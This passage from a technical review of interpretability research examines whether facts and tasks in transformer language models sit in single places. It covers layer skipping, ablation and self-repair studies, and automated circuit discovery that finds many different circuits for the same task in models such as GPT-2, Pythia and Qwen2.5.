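| Answer | Usually several tokens | One token |
| Pretrained models | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Several families, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Measure of depth | Effect of skipped layers on later positions | Layer where the answer becomes readable, and layers where patches work |

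Model size can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. The difference in measures is a more likely reason. The depth score counts only effects on later positions, so it would miss extra layers that the model uses at the last position to produce the next token. Curth and colleagues applied the lens at that last position. To explain the disagreement, they themselves point to the looser definition of difficulty in earlier studies and to averaging over many answer tokens.

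Their evidence is clearer for models that they trained on the task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, either updating all the weights or using LoRA to train a small set of additional weights, in this case only in attention. With full fine-tuning, the answers to longer stories became readable at later layers, and the models used many more layers to exchange information between tokens. With LoRA, the answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length, but patching still showed that the models used more layers for longer stories.

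The fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories longer than those in training, whereas the LoRA models kept both abilities. A general-purpose model may need its early layers for combining tokens, which leaves fewer layers for long chains of reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps, while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. Transformers can therefore learn to use more depth for harder problems, but the evidence that ordinary pretrained models do so is limited and comes mainly from one artificial task.

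### Several residual streams

All these experiments assume one residual vector per position at each layer. Hyper-connections, a newer design, give each position several parallel streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams. Each layer updates them as follows:

```
x(l+1) = H_res × x(l) + H_postᵀ × F( H_pre × x(l) )
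```

Here x(l) is a table with one row per stream, and F is the layer's usual computation. H_pre combines the four rows into a single vector as the layer's input, and H_post distributes the layer's output among the streams. H_res mixes the existing streams, so skipping F no longer leaves each stream unchanged.

The rows and columns of H_res each sum to one, so mixing the streams preserves their total. If two streams hold 4 and 0, for example, mixing might produce 3 and 1. The sum of the streams therefore changes only when a layer adds to it, as in an ordinary transformer. But layers read a weighted combination of the streams rather than their plain sum, so it also matters which stream holds the information.

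Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of them. They measured the damage as the KL divergence from the intact model's output and calculated what percentage of it the restored stream repaired. The averages over layers were:

| Streams set to zero | Repaired by restoring the first | Repaired by restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
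| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

The paper describes streams 0 and 2 as redundant because restoring either one can repair most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 contain similar representations by a standard measure, but restoring stream 3 helps much more than restoring stream 1, so streams with similar contents aren't necessarily interchangeable.

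The percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each contribute 1 in the same direction and neither duplicates the other, losing both causes damage proportional to 4, and losing one causes damage proportional to 1. Restoring one stream then repairs 75% of the damage without any redundancy. This is only a rough guide, because setting half the streams to zero is not a small change, but 75% is in the middle of the observed range.

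In a model like this, the generation position has four vectors at each layer, so a claim about location also has to specify the stream or combination of streams. Equivalently, the four vectors form one vector four times as long, with each stream occupying a quarter of it. It is therefore still possible to search for a location, although hyper-connections add another way for information to be spread out.

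Peng and colleagues tested one small model. It passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in its output probabilities instead of factual recall. Their results don't show how a large model with several streams would store or retrieve a particular fact.

### What a small effect can mean

Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 6 logits. Three very different arrangements could make the model look robust to skipping a layer:

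| Arrangement | Lead after skipping one layer | Test that reveals the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten layers each add 0.6 | 5.4 | Skipping five layers reduces the lead to 3 |
| Either of two layers can supply all 6 | 6 | Skipping both reduces the lead to 0 |
| One layer supplies all 6, but only for 3% of tokens | 6 for most tokens, 0 for the rest | Testing those tokens separately |

In every row, the top token stays the same in at least 97% of cases. Only the first two arrangements spread the function over several layers. In the third, one layer is essential, but the average hides this. Many tokens are easy to predict, so high agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence of how well the model handles rare facts or difficult reasoning. Csordás and colleagues note that in earlier studies of skipping and rearranging layers, mathematics was the main exception to this robustness. In one of those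 studies, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general-knowledge test but a larger effect on mathematics.

Skipping a layer can also have little effect because the next layer normally cancels much of what the skipped layer writes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. If one layer adds 5 to the answer's lead and the next removes 4 in response, skipping the first reduces the lead by only 1.

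Strong corrections of this kind should appear in the measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, because skipping a layer would change what the next one writes. Csordás and colleagues saw little such change in the second half of the model. The swapped MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B also kept writing much the same distinct outputs. Together, these results favour many additive contributions over redundant copies in late layers. However, this evidence is about whole layers, and the contributions to a particular fact could come from just a few of them.

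A large effect from skipping a layer doesn't identify a single place where the information is carried. Every prediction depends on the first layer, because all later layers take its output as part of their input. Skipping it destroys the answer to "The capital of France is", but it would also destroy the answer to almost any other prompt.

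## Deleting heads and neurons, and why others compensate

Skipping a layer removes dozens of attention heads and thousands of neurons at once. To be more precise, researchers delete a single head or neuron and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This is called ablation. Later components often change what they write after a deletion and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A component may therefore have contributed to a prediction even if the model still makes that prediction without it. Researchers disagree about what causes self-repair.

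### Three ways to delete a component

Deleting a component means replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt chosen at random.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that neither kind of statement produces. Mean ablation sets it to the average, 4, which removes the difference between true and false but keeps the part they share. Resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly drawn statement, either 6 or 2, so a single draw may change nothing and researchers average over many.

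The shared part matters because later components may depend on it as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results. They used averages instead.

### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose head A adds 4 to the lead of "Mary" over "John". Head B, in a later layer, adds whatever is still missing from 4:

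| Deleted | A writes | B writes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose head A produces a behaviour and head B takes over only when A is deleted. Each head looks useless when deleted alone, because the behaviour disappears only when both are deleted. Direct logit attribution would attribute the behaviour entirely to A. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs to test, and too many larger sets to test them all.

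### Mary, John and the indirect object

The best-known real case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang and colleagues gave it prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso later used a three-name version of this task on Mamba. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the other name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

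Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They took a head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names and passed it only to the logits, or only to chosen later heads, to see which connections mattered. The heads they found form a relay:

1. At the second "John", several early heads detect that the name has occurred before. They write mainly the position of the first "John".
2. At the last position, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and collect this information. They add it to the stream from which later heads make their queries, and those heads then attend less to "John".
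3. Three "name mover" heads at the last position attend mostly to "Mary" and raise her logit. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, counted from 0.

The evidence that the relay carries a position is fairly direct. When Wang and colleagues patched the four heads of step 2, the logit difference fell. Changing the position that the early heads passed on caused at least 88% of that drop, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.

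They also tried sentences that repeat both names, by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

Two more heads at the last position, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to a name as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guess that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident, which would lead to a high loss in training whenever it was wrong.

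When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so other parts of the model could still supply the answer. They repeated their search in the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer, which they called backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers. The other four were less selective, and one of them seemed to copy the subject of a clause, which is the wrong name here.

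The MLPs showed a similar pattern. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together.

Deleting heads one at a time identifies the backups poorly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of deleting each one from the intact model. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were deleted raised this to 94%.

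### The Hydra effect

Self-repair doesn't require dropout during training. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues suspected it had caused the backups.

"The Hydra Effect" deleted the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time, replacing it with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In one example, deleting the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more to the top token. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less.

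Across 1,209 factual prompts, compensation was most predictable after deletions at layer 23 of 32, where the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. After deletions in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for much of the restoration after early deletions, while MLPs accounted for almost all of it after deletions at layer 23.

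A figure of 70% can mean two very different things:

| | Deleted component had written | Later component, before → after | Total, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10 | 0 → 7 | 10 → 7 |
| Erasure | 10 | −7 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

In both rows, deleting the first component causes a drop of 3 instead of 10. In the first row, another component supplies most of what the first had contributed. In the second, the drop is smaller only because the later component stops cancelling what the first had written. McGrath and colleagues draw the same distinction with simplified models and find both effects in their results. The attention in layer 20 resembles the first row, and the late MLPs resemble the second.

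### Self-repair head by head

The studies so far used narrow tasks or deleted entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output:

```
self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect
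```

If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 and deleting the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each head matters for few tokens, so the measurements focus on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect is largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. Deleting the same head could remove all of its effect on one token and none on the next. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and identified two partial causes.

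One cause of this compensation is the final normalisation. Deleting a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation enlarges every other contribution. If the scale shrinks by about 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, which can be as much as the head contributed. This explains why even heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair, although no head or MLP receives their output.

In their summary, Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation. But they calculated that number as normalisation's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each value to between 0 and 100%. The figure is only a rough indication, and they present it as such.

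The other cause of compensation is a small set of neurons that behave as the erasure row of the table describes. In Llama-7B, the last MLP has 11,008 neurons. After one head just before this MLP was deleted, the most responsive neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the deletion. The neurons that responded varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

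Rushing and Nanda also speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that each does it only if it still needs doing. The backup name movers fit this account because they copy names in ordinary runs on other text, and also start copying names when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. Heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences don't seem to have such replacements, so the account can't cover every kind of head.

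### Deletion as a dose

Deleting a component compares only two states, present and absent, so it can't show whether a later component switches on once the signal is gone or responds gradually as the signal weakens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the signal in steps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted, such as Seattle or Paris as the location of the Space Needle. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons whose activations strongly affect the answer, which they call the core. They set a core neuron to a chosen value v and express that value as a dose, λ:

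```
m = average of the neuron's activations on the two partner statements
a = its normal activation on the current statement
λ = ( v − m ) / ( a − m )
```

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. For the neuron above, with activations of 6 and 2, m is 4. The common kinds of deletion then amount to these doses:

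| Inserted value | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing this neuron pushes the model towards "False" on both statements instead of removing the neuron's signal. On the false statement, it doubles the normal signal. Mean ablation is neutral in this example, but it can also deliver a large dose when the neuron barely distinguishes a particular pair. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, such doses reached a size of 5.1.

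At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the lead of the right answer fell. A negative contribution means that the component works against the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

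```
E(λ) = own + γ × λ
```

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. This neuron lowers the right answer's lead by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no signal. Someone who saw only the change would report 0.40 of self-repair, although the neuron lowers the lead in both cases.

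Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation exists before any deletion. In their view, the network contains components that always oppose the core's signal, and a deletion only releases them.

However, the law is also compatible with a head that acts as a backup. Head B in the two-head example follows a straight line too, with own equal to 4 and γ equal to −4. It contributes nothing when A is intact and 4 when A carries no signal. A negative γ shows that a component contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, not that it opposes the right answer in the intact model. The straight line is evidence against a component that stays idle until the signal falls below some threshold.

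### How far the dose law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons, and found that 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope doesn't establish that the response is a straight line, so they also fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the same points with about a quarter of the squared error. The response is therefore smooth and nearly, but not exactly, straight, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1.

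The directions were chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportions are weak evidence of how common counterweights are in a network as a whole.

For an independent test, they returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this time with the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in later layers, where changes to the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 was the strongest, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Earlier work had found that this head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict.

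Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7. That suggests 11.10 had been responding largely through 10.7. But ten heads are a small sample, and the results depend heavily on the measurement in the intact model. Without it, two of the seven heads fail the test, and one head passes even though the core can't influence it.

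Ahmad and colleagues dispute Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has no single explanation. Their law accounts for some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, since a replacement from a random prompt causes a disturbance of random size. But the law describes the shape of the response, not its cause. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the later components' activations change because their inputs have changed, or whether those components' effect takes a different route through components further on. Rushing and Nanda's erasing neurons could be counterweights, in which case the two accounts partly overlap.

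Ahmad and colleagues checked three responsive neurons, one in each of three models, and found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in their contributions to the right answer. Those contributions went from negative to positive as the dose fell, and rescaling can't reverse a sign. But the researchers swapped the core's activation for an opposite one rather than deleting it, so there was no particular reason for the final vector to shrink. They say the result doesn't carry over to deletions, which Rushing and Nanda studied, so the dispute over normalisation is narrower than it looks.

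*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports evidence on both sides from Pythia-410M. As the researchers deleted ten retrieval heads one by one, other heads' suppression of copied tokens faded almost to nothing. This looks like existing suppression gradually lifting. But when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads among these didn't increase their contribution, although they had after a full deletion. The missing output alone therefore doesn't explain the backup heads' response, which must depend on something further downstream.

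The dose law is well supported only for two tasks, each with two possible answers, at one answer position and within the range of natural activations. Ahmad and colleagues haven't tested it on longer generated text. They also accept that other networks or tasks could contain genuine spares that do nothing until a deletion activates them.

### Do one or two neurons hold the verdict?

The core neurons are among the strongest candidates for a single locus in a large language model. To measure their importance, Ahmad and colleagues gave them the activations from the partner statement and recorded the lead of the right answer, added up over the true and the false statement:

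| Model | Core neurons | Lead, intact | Lead after the swap | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

One neuron in Llama, out of several hundred thousand, can account for a remarkably large share, though the percentages make the core look about twice as important as it is. A swap removes the neuron's support for the right answer and also adds support for the wrong one. If ten neurons each contributed 1 to a lead of 10, swapping one would change its 1 to −1 and reduce the lead to 8. By this measure, its share would be 20%, although it supplied 10%. Swapping every activation in the model would turn Llama's lead of 7.78 into −7.78, a share of 200%. If a complete reversal counts as 100%, the core accounts for 26 to 28%.

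The first of three conditions for a single locus is that altering it alone removes the behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues report the two kinds of statement separately for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In all three models, the right answer still led on average for both kinds after the swap, so the core fails this condition.

The same runs test the second condition, that the component is sufficient when everything else carries the wrong information. When a model reads a false statement but the core's activation is taken from its true partner, only the core carries the information for answering "True". The models still leaned towards "False", so the core isn't sufficient either.

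The third condition is that nothing else does the same job. Most of the lead comes from outside the core, and other components also compensate for the swap. In Gemma, one neuron in layer 38 restored 17% of what the swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones.

Pushing the core further reversed the average answer on both kinds of statement in all three models, somewhere between doses of −1 and −3. At −3, the core's signal is reversed and three times its normal strength, which is enough to outweigh the other contributions. Someone who tested only such large doses would conclude that one neuron controls Llama's verdict, even though that neuron supplies only about a quarter of it in an ordinary run.

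## Searching for the smallest sufficient circuit

Automated circuit discovery searches for a combination of heads and neurons that is enough for a task, which deleting them one at a time doesn't show. A program starts with the whole model, removes the connections that seem to matter least, and returns the rest as the circuit. This circuit often contains only a few percent of the model's connections and still performs the task, but the model may contain many other circuits that perform it too.

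### Scoring, pruning and testing

The input to each head or MLP is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can change what one component contributes to another's input without changing what it contributes to the others. Each such link is called an edge, and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges between its heads and MLPs.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC, a search method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

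1. Run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer.
2. Working back from the output, take one edge at a time and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If this barely changes the next-token probabilities, leave the edge corrupted. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Test the remaining circuit on new prompts.

The rule in step 3 compares the KL divergence from the full model before and after the change:

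```
remove edge e if   KL( full, circuit without e ) − KL( full, circuit ) < threshold
```

Small losses add up over thousands of removals. For Pythia-1.4B, the threshold was 0.00063, but the circuit used to choose that threshold ended with a KL divergence of 0.50, about 800 times as large.

Faster methods avoid testing every edge separately. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. Other methods give each edge an adjustable switch, then train the switches to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible.

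The last step is to measure faithfulness, either by KL divergence or by how often the circuit gives the right answer. Makou and colleagues' circuits for Pythia-1.4B kept 2.8% of the edges on average. In models with at least 160 million parameters, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Across all sizes, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and almost to zero in the rest.

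A search that stops after finding one sufficient circuit can't show that nothing else produces the same behaviour. The circuit looks like the single place responsible because removing it destroys the behaviour and keeping only that circuit preserves it.

### Every circuit in a very small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations are unique in networks small enough to search completely. It calls an explanation "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a valid explanation.

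Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates:

```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that matched its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

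They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for known algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. This may matter for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks.

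The counts probably include many minor variations, since adding an unnecessary connection to a perfect circuit can leave it perfect. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it is an easy test to pass. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

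### Two circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained switches on the edges to find one circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for using the same edges again:

```
loss = task error + penalty for size + penalty if the rest still works + penalty for overlap
```

Each circuit was tested with every edge outside it set to zero. On the indirect-object task, where the model has to choose "Mary" over "John", two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

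Two random sets of edges, the same sizes as the indirect-object circuits, would share about 46 edges. The real circuits share twice as many, though Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance.

Tests with a circuit removed also suggest that the shared edges matter. Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though it left 93% of the second circuit in place, along with everything that belongs to neither. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit when they are active.

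Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits had 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them, though 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy.

Just three of them achieved 86.7%. They connect the input to the first MLP, the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In this circuit nothing reaches the head's queries and keys, so it should attend to all tokens equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

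This explanation is inferred from the wiring, but it shows how a circuit could succeed without working as the full model does. In an ordinary run, the same head attends mainly to the right name and lowers that name's score.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't indispensable. Removing all three from their existing circuits lowered average accuracy to 52%. When they searched for new circuits without these edges, they found none with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. But the search succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the two names. The split makes the task much easier because the answer within each group is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could simply copy the name in that position.

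They also tried removing the three edges from the intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain.

### How much depends on the search method

Other search methods gave unstable results too. ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. EAP found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

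With a third method, Edge Pruning, the stability depended on what the circuit had to reproduce. When it only had to favour the right answer, the two least similar circuits for the indirect-object task overlapped by 6%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 34%. Some of the variety therefore arises because more circuits can favour "Mary" over "John" than can reproduce the whole output.

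Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If edges contribute roughly additively to the right answer's lead, different sets of edges can have nearly the same total. A circuit only needs a total that keeps the right answer ahead, and there are about 848 million ways to choose just 10 edges out of 40. The proof shows that alternative circuits exist, but not that the model uses each of them.

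The wrong circuit may also get the better faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared equal-sized circuits that four search methods had found in language models. In 13 to 24% of pairs, the circuit with the better KL score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to components inside the circuit. In one task, the model has to complete a year so that it comes after one already mentioned. When they compared pairs of edited versions of the known circuit, the worse circuit scored better in 4% of pairs if the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53% if they were zero. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 cases selected for this test.

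Some of these disagreements may only reflect different goals, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely while giving the same top answer less often. The effect of zeros is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues used zeros in most of their experiments, so their circuits may work well in a network that is mostly zeroed out, which isn't how the model normally runs.

### Different edges, similar performance

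Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits compute different things. The model reads five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The task is always the same, but the tokens can be common or rare.

They used four ranges of token frequency and a mixed control, with three sets of prompts for each. Running ACDC on five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Overlap here means the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit:

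| Model | Overlap, same frequency range | Overlap, different ranges | Accuracy on the same range | Accuracy on other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Repeated searches on the same word-frequency range found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits for different ranges. The slightly lower overlap between ranges is therefore weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for common and rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

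Pythia-1.4B had one exception that the averages don't show. Its circuits from rarer tokens scored 92% on more common tokens, but circuits from more common tokens scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens kept more edges.

The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a common core. In models of 160 million parameters or more, this core performed almost as well as the full circuits. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since the edges that met this requirement in Pythia-1.4B recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

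Makou and colleagues also report that adding edges specific to one frequency range to this stricter core helped the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as it helped that range. But the added edges probably included many that several ranges share, which would be expected to help them all. The gain on the original range equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, yet they find elsewhere that edges unique to one range contribute almost nothing to that gap.

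Another test replaced the residual vector at the last position with one from a prompt in a different range. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time. Late in the network, however, such a patch would succeed even if the model had computed the answers to the two prompts differently.

The control experiment is more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from memory, depending on a cue. Deletions had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall. The same circuit tests detected this difference, so the lack of a clear difference in Pythia isn't simply due to insensitive tests.

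### Do some models concentrate a task in fewer heads?

The number of heads in a circuit may depend on the design of attention. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory:

```
multi-head:      head i uses query(i), key(i), value(i)
grouped-query:   head i uses query(i), key(g), value(g), where g is the group of head i
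```

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, continuing a repeated sequence and recalling facts. He removed heads in order of importance until 80% of the performance was gone:

| Model | Heads removed, indirect object | Heads removed, repeated sequence | Heads removed, shared facts |
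|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a task in one or two heads, while multi-head attention spreads it over tens to hundreds. His results don't fully support this. Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, needed only two to five heads for the indirect-object task, and Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, needed up to six for repeated sequences. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 heads when Venkatesh used only the facts that all three models in its family knew, but 4 when he used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew.

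The counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia also use different units. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts all of them. Removing six sets affects about 40 heads, more than the 22 to 28 needed in Pythia for repeated sequences. The contrast on facts would remain if heads were counted in both models, but removing even one set there affects several heads.

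In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for facts and indirect objects was in the first layer, where damage can ruin almost any prediction. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer. This comparison shows that the first-layer head matters more, but not that it does anything specific to facts or names.

The paper is a preprint by one author, and some of its statements conflict. For example, the number of removals Qwen2.5-0.5B needed for facts is eight in the text but one in the table. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and the prompts for facts had different formats. Venkatesh's explanation is therefore still a hypothesis, and he acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require models that differ only in their attention design.

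### Functions smaller than a head

A head may be the wrong unit to count in either design. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small into smaller parts with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

```
W = σ1 × u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 × u2 v2ᵀ + ...
```

Each term of the matrix that determines what a head moves reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to another, with strength σ. The researchers multiplied every term by a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's output with as few terms as possible.

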